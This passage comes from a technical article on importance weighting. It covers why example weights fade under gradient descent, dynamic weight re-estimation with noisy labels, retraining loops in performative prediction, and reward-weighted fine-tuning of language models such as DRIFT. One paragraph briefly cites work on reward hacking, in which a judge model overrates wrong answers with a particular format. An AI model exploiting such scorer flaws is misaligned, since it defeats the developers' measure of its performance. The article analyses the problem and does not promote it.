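| 1,000 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.14 |

The classifier labels both training examples correctly from the first step, so the weights affect only how it labels new inputs between them. With $W = 10$, it labels an input at −0.4 as positive at time 1 and as negative from time 10 onwards.

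Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, training it by gradient descent on the logistic loss moves it towards the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with its score, so the nearest examples eventually dominate the gradient. A weight only acts like extra copies of an example, so it doesn't change which boundary has the largest margin.

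Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The distance to it typically falls as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues warn that other optimizers, such as Adam, can have a different limit. Byrd and Lipton nevertheless saw the effect of the example weights fade with Adam too.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, added weights to the theory. They assume that every weight lies between $1/M$ and $M$ and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. For separable data, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of order

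$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, and $p^*$ gives each example's share in determining the best boundary. The weights $w$ appear only in the numerator, so they can speed up or delay convergence but can't change the limit. Large weights on the examples nearest the boundary tend to speed it up. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove under further assumptions that a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters leads to the same maximum margin whatever the weights.

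The speed of learning can matter a great deal in a short training run. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model with the same imbalance, the last distinction takes 3.2 times as long to learn as the first if the examples are unweighted, and 1.13 times as long if the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of frequency.

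### Weights that change during training

Recomputing the weights doesn't necessarily keep their effect from fading. In the two-example problem, if $W$ varies during training, $Wt$ becomes the sum of all the weights applied so far, and the weights affect the boundary only through their average. If $W$ stays between 1 and 10, so does its average, and the effect fades. The effect can last if $W$ grows without limit. For example, when $W = t$, the boundary tends to −1/3.

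*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves similar results for a broad class of methods that may assign new weights at every step. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. The class includes Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. It also includes dynamic importance weighting, which re-estimates the weights while a classifier trains, although the results apply to it only if its weights meet the theorems' conditions.

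The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Every gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the outputs exactly. Training therefore ends at the same parameters under any sequence of example weights that brings the training error to zero. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of digits. Unweighted training, fixed importance weights and Group DRO all converged to the same model.

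The result extends to very wide neural networks with squared loss, assuming that each weight settles at a positive constant and the learning rate is small. These assumptions guarantee that the training error reaches zero. Linear classifiers with logistic loss need a weaker condition. If the weights stay above some positive lower bound, the training error goes to zero, and the classifier's direction settles, then that direction is the maximum-margin one. Weights that fall to zero would violate the lower bound, but a weight equal to the model's current probability of the correct label would satisfy it if training succeeds, because it then rises towards 1 on every example.

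Xu and colleagues considered weights produced by a second model trained jointly with the classifier. They conjectured that these weights would drift towards the same constant for every example, and the results of a small experiment were consistent with this.

Adding a weak L2 penalty does little to restore the effect of the weights. Zhai and colleagues show for squared loss that if the regularized model's training error falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted model by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The weights therefore matter only when the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit.

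### Losses and data that preserve the effect

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their effect because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. With the logistic loss, an example with ten times the weight of another needs a score only 2.3 higher for their gradients to match. They replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/m$ for large $m$. The gradient is then $W/m^2$, and in the two-example problem the ratio $m_+/m_-$ tends to $W^{1/3}$. For $W = 10$, the boundary settles at −0.37.

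The cube root also explains why, in their model problem, the best weight for correcting an imbalance of $\tau$ to 1 between the classes is of order $\tau^3$, not $\tau$. The usual importance weights are too weak here, whereas the flattening used for regression was meant to weaken them.

They tested the loss on cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, and on celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlated with gender. The table gives mean accuracy on balanced test sets over ten runs. "Stronger" weights are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for the cats and dogs and 2 for the celebrity photographs.

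| Weights and stopping | Animals, standard loss | Animals, polynomial loss | Photographs, standard loss | Photographs, polynomial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full training | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Usual, full training | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Stronger, full training | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Usual, early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Stronger, early stopping | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

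In full training, weights helped only with the polynomial loss. But on the photographs, weighted training with the standard loss, stopped early, beat full training with the polynomial loss. Wang and colleagues report no early-stopped run without weights, so some of that gain may have come from stopping early rather than the weights.

Weights also keep their effect when the model can't separate the data. Xu and colleagues show that, on the inseparable part of the data, a linear classifier converges to a finite solution that depends on the weights. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study a common case in which developers retrain only a network's last layer. For normally distributed features and squared loss, they derive the weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, this weight is 7 with five examples per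 feature, although the ratio of the class frequencies is only 4, and no finite weight equalizes the error rates with fewer than 2.5 examples per feature.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

None of these experiments trained a language model to write responses, so the implications for fine-tuning are inferences. The clearest is that short fine-tuning runs probably end while the weights, and any errors in them, still matter. Fine-tuning often lasts one to three epochs, far short of the 100 or more that BERT needed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that held-out loss is lowest by about two epochs and then rises. In one case, a model's score for following instructions fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Weighting may still not help, since Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real applications in which reweighting brought no significant gain even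 with early stopping.

Some fine-tuning runs are longer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of updates, many epochs on a small set of long reasoning examples beat fewer epochs on a larger set. Weights could lose much of their effect in such runs, so a comparison of fixed and recomputed weights might find no difference simply because training lasted long enough to hide it.

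Language data also contain conflicts that training cannot remove, because different tokens can follow the same context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed a linear model trained on such data. The model learns the observed odds among the tokens that follow each context in the data, and these odds are finite. Only the remaining differences in score grow without limit. Weights that even out a split between answers beginning with "yes" and "no" should therefore keep their effect however long training lasts. Most long responses are unique after the first few tokens, so the weights' effect should fade there.

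The theorems also require positive weights, so they don't cover reinforcement learning with negative advantages. They may apply to a reward model trained for many epochs on preference pairs with positive weights, because reward models usually use a logistic loss.

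## Re-estimating weights while a classifier trains

In the straight-line examples, the importance weights were known. A developer usually has to estimate them from samples of the training and target distributions, and for images this can be as hard as the classification task itself. Recomputing the estimates during training can improve them even though the target distribution never changes.

### The circular dependency

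Suppose a developer has 50,000 training images, many with wrong labels, and a separate set of 1,000 with correct labels. The errors change how labels relate to images, so the importance weight, $p(x,y)/q(x,y)$, must depend on both the image $x$ and its label $y$. A function that computes this ratio takes both as inputs, whereas the classifier takes only the image. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* that when classification needs a deep network, estimating the weights therefore needs a method at least as powerful.

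One solution is to estimate the ratio on features, the much shorter list of numbers that a trained network computes from each image. Fang and colleagues prove that a fixed, deterministic transformation leaves the ratio unchanged if it is invertible, meaning that no two examples have the same features. The change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But a network that hasn't learned the task may discard details that matter, which breaks the condition. Good weights therefore require good features, which require a well-trained classifier, which in turn requires good weights. Fang and colleagues call this the *circular dependency*.

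In *static importance weighting*, the developer trains a classifier without weights, uses its features to estimate the weights once, then trains a second classifier with those weights. The first classifier has learned from the wrong labels, so its features are biased too. *Dynamic importance weighting* re-estimates the weights at every step, using the network being trained.

### One step of the dynamic method

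The version that Fang and colleagues recommend reduces each example to a single number, its current loss:

1. The software runs a small batch of training images and a small batch of correctly labelled validation images through the current network, and computes the loss on each.
2. It finds weights that make the distribution of the training losses resemble that of the validation losses.
3. It multiplies each training loss by its weight, treating the weight as a constant.
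4. It updates the network with the gradient of the weighted loss and moves on to the next batch.

Step 2 uses *kernel mean matching*, which minimizes

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi(z_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(v_j) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ are the $n$ training losses and $v_j$ the $m$ validation losses. The function $\phi$ expands each loss into a long list of features, so that matching the averages of these features matches the whole distribution and not only its mean. The weights must lie between zero and a cap, and must average about 1.

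For example, suppose 60% of the images in a training batch have correct labels and losses near 0.2, while the other 40% have wrong labels and losses near 3. If almost all the validation losses are near 0.2, matching the training losses to them gives the correctly labelled images a weight of about 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the wrongly labelled ones a weight near zero. These are also the true importance weights if each image has only one right label.

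The method gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, even if one is a difficult image with the right label and the other is an easier image with the wrong label. Another version matches the outputs of a hidden layer separately for each class. This uses more information but leaves few images per class in a batch.

Matching losses is easier than estimating the full density ratio because the weights only have to reproduce the target's loss for the current network. Many sets of weights can do that, but a set that works now may fail once the network changes, so the method recomputes the weights at every step.

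### Wrong labels and rare classes

Fang and colleagues tested the methods on three image collections: Fashion-MNIST (ten types of clothing and accessories), CIFAR-10 (ten types of object) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred types). In one experiment, they replaced 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The validation set had 1,000 correctly labelled images. The table gives mean test accuracy over five runs.

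| Weights | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 69.6% | 46.3% |
| Static, from raw pixels | 80.5% | 44.3% | 10.6% |
| Static, from hidden features | 82.4% | 65.6% | 11.7% |
| Static, from losses | 88.7% | 76.4% | 47.4% |
| Dynamic, from losses | 88.3% | 80.4% | 53.7% |

The results from raw pixels show that poor weights can be much worse than none. Recomputing weights from losses added 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100 but nothing on Fashion-MNIST. With losses, the static method beat the raw-pixel weights by 32 points on CIFAR-10, so the paper understates the gain when it describes the method as only slightly better than estimating weights without features.

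It isn't clear which part of the dynamic method produces the gain. Fang and colleagues also tested a variant that recomputed the weights for each batch but froze the network that supplied the losses. It reached 75.3% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the static method, which suggests that the improving network matters most. But with hidden features instead of losses, the same variant reached 78.2%, and letting the network improve brought no further gain.

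The validation images were also in the training set because a competing method required it, so the network may have had lower losses on them than on new images from the target. This would bias the weights.

The second experiment used *class-prior shift*, in which only the frequencies of the classes change. The Fashion-MNIST training set had 4,000 images in each of eight classes and 100 or 200 times fewer in the other two, bags and ankle boots. The test set had equal numbers of every class, and the validation set had just ten images per class.

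| Weights | Accuracy, ratio 100 | Accuracy, ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Static, from raw pixels | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Dynamic, from losses | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| True weights | 83.3% | 80.2% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points. At a ratio of 100, the dynamic weights had an average error of 0.45 and the static ones 1.10, but better estimates couldn't help much when even the true weights didn't improve on unweighted training. The true weights may not have helped because the effect of weighting fades in long training runs. Another possible reason is that there were few rare images. The true weights are 0.8 for a common class and 80 for a rare one, so the 80 rare images carry a fifth of the total weight, and the effective sample size of the 32,080 training images is only about 1,900.

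Neither experiment covers a change in the inputs alone. Lu and colleagues tested this by rotating Fashion-MNIST images by different typical angles in training and testing. Their method alternates between training a weight model for five epochs and the classifier for ten. With the largest shift, it reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 60.1% without weights, 65.7% with flattened weights and 66.7% with relative weights. The methods also minimize different objectives, so the gain isn't due to recomputing alone.

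In all these experiments, samples from the target set the goal before training starts, and the classifier does not influence them. Recomputing the weights therefore corrects the estimate of the weights without changing the goal.

### A faster version

Finding the best weights for every batch is expensive. The original method sends each batch from the graphics processor to the main processor, solves a quadratic optimization problem there until it converges, and sends the weights back. The network then changes and the solution is out of date. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, replace the full solution with a few small updates, and in their experiments with a single one:

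$$w \leftarrow \Pi_Q\big(w - \eta\,\nabla J(w)\big).$$

Here $J$ measures the mismatch between the weighted training losses and the validation losses, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_Q$ moves the result to the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints. The update starts from the weight each example had when it last appeared in a batch. It runs entirely on the GPU and works with several measures of mismatch, including one based on KL divergence.

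The paper proves that the expected squared gradient of the weighted training loss falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{S}$ after $S$ rounds. The main conditions are that the losses and weights have upper limits, the gradient of the loss changes smoothly, and the random gradients are unbiased with limited variance. The weights must also move slowly relative to the classifier:

$$\lVert \eta\,\nabla_w J \rVert_1 \le \lVert \alpha\,\nabla_\theta R \rVert_2^2,$$

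where $R$ is the weighted training loss and $\alpha$ is the classifier's learning rate. As the classifier settles, the weights must settle too. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so the first condition isn't automatic, and the experiments used preset step sizes without a reported check of the last one. The theorem also doesn't show that the weights approach the true density ratio. It guarantees that training settles, which it could also do with wrong weights.

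The experiments again used 40% wrong labels, with larger networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the 2020 experiments. They also covered ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, with 20,000 correctly labelled images for validation. The original method was too slow to finish training on ImageNet. Accuracies are means over three runs.

| Weights | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
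|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 62.9% | 38.7% | 57.7% |
| Random | 73.5% | 82.7% | 53.6% | Not tested |
| Original dynamic | 89.6% | 85.4% | 61.4% | Not finished |
| Accelerated, kernel mean matching | 88.9% | 86.7% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| Accelerated, KL divergence | 89.2% | 87.1% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

On CIFAR-10, random weights produced most of the improvement over unweighted training, even though they contain no information about which labels are wrong. They may slow the network's memorization of wrong labels. Comparing the correct weights only with unweighted training would therefore exaggerate their contribution.

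One epoch on ImageNet took 12 minutes without weights, 5.7 hours with the original dynamic method and 16 minutes with the accelerated one. At that rate, the planned 300 epochs would have taken about 71 days with the original method. Much of the saving came from ordinary engineering. In a timing of ten training steps, the accelerated method saved 72 seconds of CPU time, 53 of them by no longer rebuilding the validation-data loader at every step. On CIFAR-10, even the faster of the two accelerated versions took more than twice as long as unweighted training.

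Recomputing weights can add a lot of noise when the validation set is small. When Fang and colleagues cut the validation set from 1,000 images to 10 on CIFAR-10, the original method's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 61.0%, slightly below unweighted training. The accuracy of the accelerated version with KL divergence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. The original method computes the weights from scratch in each batch, so it overfits when there are very few validation images. The accelerated method makes small changes to stored values, which probably averages out some of the noise.

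### When a retraining loop settles

A classifier can also change the target itself. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such cases by letting the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depend on the model's parameters $\theta$. Developers often respond by retraining on the latest data:

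$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Three numbers determine whether this is sure to settle. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit, measured by the earth mover's distance (the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other). The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The *curvature* $\gamma$, which must be positive, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

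If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gradients differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. With curvature of at least $\gamma$, a gradient difference of that size moves the best model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore shrinks any difference between models if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and the loop converges to a single *stable point*, a model that retraining on its own data leaves unchanged.

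In one of the paper's counterexamples, the model predicts a single number $\theta$, and the outcome is then $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. The loss is the squared error, for which $\gamma = \beta$. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$, so the condition for convergence is that the response slope $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

| Retraining round | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
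| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 13.188 |

With a slope of 0.5, the distance to the stable point at 2 halves every round. With a slope of 1.5, there is a stable point at −2, but the distance to it grows by half every round. In both loops, each new model fits its training data perfectly, so the training loss does not show that the second loop is moving away from its stable point.

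Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three requirements is dropped. This is a worst-case result, so a particular loop may converge without meeting all three. They simulated credit scoring with applicants who could alter three of ten features to look more creditworthy. When the developer took one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, the loop converged at the small sensitivities they tried, even though all of them were above the proven limit for that method.

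Repeated retraining can converge on a model that isn't the best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a coin example in which a feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5 + \theta x$, and the actual probability is $0.5 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining converges to $\theta = 0.25$. At $x = 1$, the prediction and the actual probability are both 75%, and the expected squared error is 0.188. A model with $\theta = 0.33$ predicts 83% when the actual probability is 77%, but its error is lower, at 0.183, because it makes the coin more predictable. The paper notes that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that model produces, while checking whether it is the best requires comparing all models, each on the data it would produce.

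Keeping part of the data fixed makes convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that in repeated retraining, the factor shrinks from $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ to $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ if a share $\alpha$ of the data doesn't respond to the model.

In the loop with slope 1.5, if half the outcomes stay at 1 whatever the model predicts, the average outcome is $1 + 0.75\theta$ and the loop converges to 4. The loop converges whenever more than a third of the outcomes stay at 1 in this way.

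In dynamic importance weighting, the whole target is fixed, so its sensitivity is zero. Only the estimated weights change with the network, and the accelerated method limits how fast they change. Weights computed only from the model being trained, like the self-reinforcing token weights in some fine-tuning methods, have no fixed target outside the model.

A penalty on large parameters can also stabilize a loop by adding curvature. Adding $\theta^2$ to the loss in the slope-1.5 loop changes the update to $\theta_{t+1} = 0.5 + 0.75\theta_t$, which converges to 2. The penalty also determines where the loop ends up, since the only stable point without it was −2.

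Neural network losses generally lack the curvature the theorem requires, so it doesn't directly cover language models. But the same kind of loop arises when language models train on their own responses. Perdomo and colleagues note that a policy in reinforcement learning determines which states and actions appear in its data. Collecting a batch with one policy and then finding the best policy for that batch is a form of repeated retraining.

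## Language-model training with weights fixed by reward

A developer can avoid the retraining loop by sampling all responses from one frozen model, scoring them, and giving each a weight that depends on its score. The data and example weights then stay fixed while the policy changes during training.

### The target of reward maximization with a KL penalty

Developers who train a language model to earn reward often also penalize it for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt $x$, they maximize

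$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

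Solving this for the reward gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting that into $J$ cancels the reference and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use this result to replace reinforcement learning with weighted SFT. They have no samples from $\pi^*$, but by the importance-weighting identity, samples from the reference will do if each has the weight

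$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The current policy does not appear in this formula, so policy drift leaves the weight valid.

Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often, with rewards 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = (e+1)/2 = 1.86$, the weights are 1.46 and 0.54, and the target policy gives the two answers 73% and 27% of the time. If the current policy gives the better answer with probability $p$, the weighted loss pushes that answer's log-odds up with strength $0.73 - p$. This is 0.23 at the start and 0.13 when $p$ reaches 60%. If training overshoots to 80%, the same weights push $p$ back down toward 73%.

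Some methods use the reward itself as the weight. For a non-negative reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}R\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)R\right],$$

because a positive number is never smaller than one plus its logarithm. Maximizing the right-hand side is reward-weighted SFT. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that the bound is tight only when the policy equals the data-collecting policy, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that it loosens as the policy drifts. The weights still represent the same target. With rewards of 2 and 1 in the two-answer example, training settles at 67%, although always giving the better answer would earn more. Drift therefore weakens the connection between the loss and the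 expected reward, but the weights remain correct for the distribution they fit.

### Errors that valid weights don't prevent

An error in the reward multiplies the weight. If a scorer overrates a flawed answer by 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer's weight relative to the others is $e^3$, or about 20, times too large. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model judge that may give high marks to wrong answers with a particular format. Fixed samples offer some protection because training can't find new responses that the scorer overrates, but the scorer's existing mistakes remain in the data.

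High-reward responses may also be missing from the data. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that the exponential weight only redistributes probability among responses that the reference can already produce. A finite sample is more limiting in practice. Suppose the reference solves a type of problem 1% of the time, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The target then gives correct answers 99.6% of the probability. But 16 sampled responses to one problem include no correct answer 85% of the time, so across many such problems, correct answers receive only about 15% of the total weight.

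Limited model capacity matters because weighted SFT minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, while reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Both are zero at $\pi^*$ if the model can represent it. Suppose it can't, because the target splits almost all its probability between the number pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) but the model samples each number independently. Weighted SFT then makes 2 and 3 equally likely in both positions, so half its pairs are wrong, while reinforcement learning can settle on one correct pair. A language model conditions each token on earlier ones, so it can represent this particular target, but the same problem can arise with harder targets. Mu and colleagues prove that the two divergences nearly agree when the policy is close to $\pi^*$, but this result doesn't apply if the model can't get close.

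### Repeated rounds and a sharper target

The idea of fitting a policy to its own reward-weighted behaviour is older than language models. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used it to train simulated robot arms. In each round, the robot tries randomly varied motor commands, and a regression then fits the policy to them, with weights that fall exponentially as a command's penalty rises. They also re-estimated the steepness of the exponential during training, which made learning four times as fast in a one-dimensional example.

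Each new round uses the latest policy as its reference. In the two-answer example, each round multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e$, so after five rounds the odds are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The table compares this with two ways of keeping the original reference.

| Round | Sample from the latest policy | Keep the original target | Half reference data, half reweighted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
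| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 67.4% |

The reward and the weighting rule stay the same, but the target in the first column changes every round. Five rounds with $\beta = 1$ have the same target as one round with $\beta = 0.2$. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derive this equivalence for image generators trained on pictures that users select, in the limit where users choose from many pictures. They prove that the spread of rewards shrinks to zero over repeated rounds and that the model converges to the highest-reward part of its original distribution.

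A developer can keep the original target by reusing the reference samples, or by sampling from the latest policy $\pi_t$ and multiplying each exponential weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_t$. In the example, both corrected weights equal 1.86 after the first round, so a second round changes nothing. The developer has to recompute this correction for each new batch because it depends on the policy that produced the samples.

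The last column of the table mixes in reference data, as Ferbach and colleagues also do. No answer can then fall below half its original probability, and the loop settles at 67.5%. Using several rewards can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reports image experiments in which repeated selection by a single reward collapsed diversity, while a mixture of three rewards did best.

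Developers sometimes want the sharper target. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a setting. Keeping the initial model as the reference preserves the KL-regularized goal, while replacing the reference every round removes that goal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a method that periodically resets the reference because the penalty for moving away from a fixed one eventually stalls training.

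Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the repeated method reaches the best policy when the weight is the expected return itself. The proof requires positive rewards, a starting policy that can take every action, and a policy that can represent each update exactly. A neural network may not meet the last condition. Adding a positive constant to every reward also slows the method. If two answers start equally likely, five rounds raise the better one's probability to 97% when the rewards are 2 and 1, but only to 62% when they are 11 and 10. Exponential weights avoid this problem because any constant added to the rewards cancels when the weights are divided by $Z$.

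Exponential weights have a different drawback when the outcome is partly random. Suppose one action always earns 2, while another earns 3 or 0 with equal chance. The first has the higher average reward, but with $\beta = 1$ the second has the higher average weight, $(e^3+1)/2 \approx 10.5$ compared with $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Štrupl and colleagues show that an increasing transformation of the reward can change the best policy, contrary to what Peters and Schaal had assumed.

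### DRIFT

Mu and colleagues applied exponential weights to problems that a model may attempt several times. A frozen copy of the initial model attempts each mathematics problem, and after a wrong answer it receives the message "Incorrect. Please think again." The trajectory ends at the first correct answer or after five attempts. They collect 16 trajectories per problem before training and give each one the return

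$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times 0.9^{L-1} - 0.5\left(1 - \frac{E}{L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of attempts and $E$ the number of different answers. The return rewards early success and penalizes repetition. With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, modest differences in return become very large differences in weight:

| Trajectory | Return | Weight before normalization |
|---|---|---|
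| Correct on the first attempt | 1 | 22,026 |
| Correct on the second, no repeats | 0.9 | 8,103 |
| Correct on the fifth, no repeats | 0.66 | 707 |
| Five different wrong answers | 0 | 1 |
| The same wrong answer five times | −0.4 | 0.02 |

The method then divides by the average over the problem's 16 trajectories, which is an estimate of $Z$. If four trajectories succeed on the first attempt, four succeed on the second, and eight give five different wrong answers, the weights are 2.9, 1.1 and 0.0001 respectively, and the effective sample size is 6.6. An estimated weight cannot exceed 16, however rare success is, but the true weight is about 100 in the earlier example with a 1% success rate.

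Mu and colleagues train the model only on the last response in each trajectory, with the earlier attempts and feedback as context, although the derivation applies the weight to every response. They made this change because the earlier responses in a successful trajectory were all wrong, and a large weight would teach the model to imitate them. On 500 competition problems, training on the last response alone gave higher accuracy than training on all responses.

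The experiments compared DRIFT with UFO, an online method that generates new trajectories throughout training, and with unweighted SFT on DRIFT's own trajectories. The table shows the share of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Model | Before training | Unweighted SFT | UFO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.4% | 54.9% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
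| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 68.3% |

DRIFT and UFO performed about equally well. On both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, DRIFT scored about a point higher in mathematics, while UFO scored higher on the general benchmarks, by 0.3 points with Qwen and 2.2 with Llama. Some of UFO's advantage on multiple-choice questions came from its working through the options one by one.

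The gain over unweighted SFT is clearer, but simply discarding failed trajectories might have produced much of it. About 26% of the trajectories ended without a correct answer. Unweighted SFT gives these failures full weight, while the exponential weights nearly remove them whenever the same problem also has a successful trajectory.

DRIFT mainly saves computing time. Mu and colleagues timed 200 training steps, including trajectory generation, on two sets of four GPUs. As the number of allowed attempts rose, DRIFT's time stayed close to SFT's, while UFO became much slower.

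They also collected new trajectories from the partly trained model after 100 steps. This raised the average on Qwen2.5-3B from 60.5% to 61.2% for the same total of 200 steps. They attribute the gain to better coverage of useful responses. But exponential weights on samples from the new model also sharpen the target, as in a second round of reward-weighted regression, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training with DRIFT for 100 steps and then with UFO for 100 gave a larger gain, 2.3 points over UFO alone.

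### Weights for whole segments

One reward for a whole response doesn't show which parts of it were good. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in simulated robot control. They trained a model on preferences between pairs of movement segments to predict an advantage for each action, but the preference labels constrain only the sum of the advantages over a segment. Many ways of dividing that sum among the actions fit the labels equally well, so the value for a single action can be almost arbitrary.

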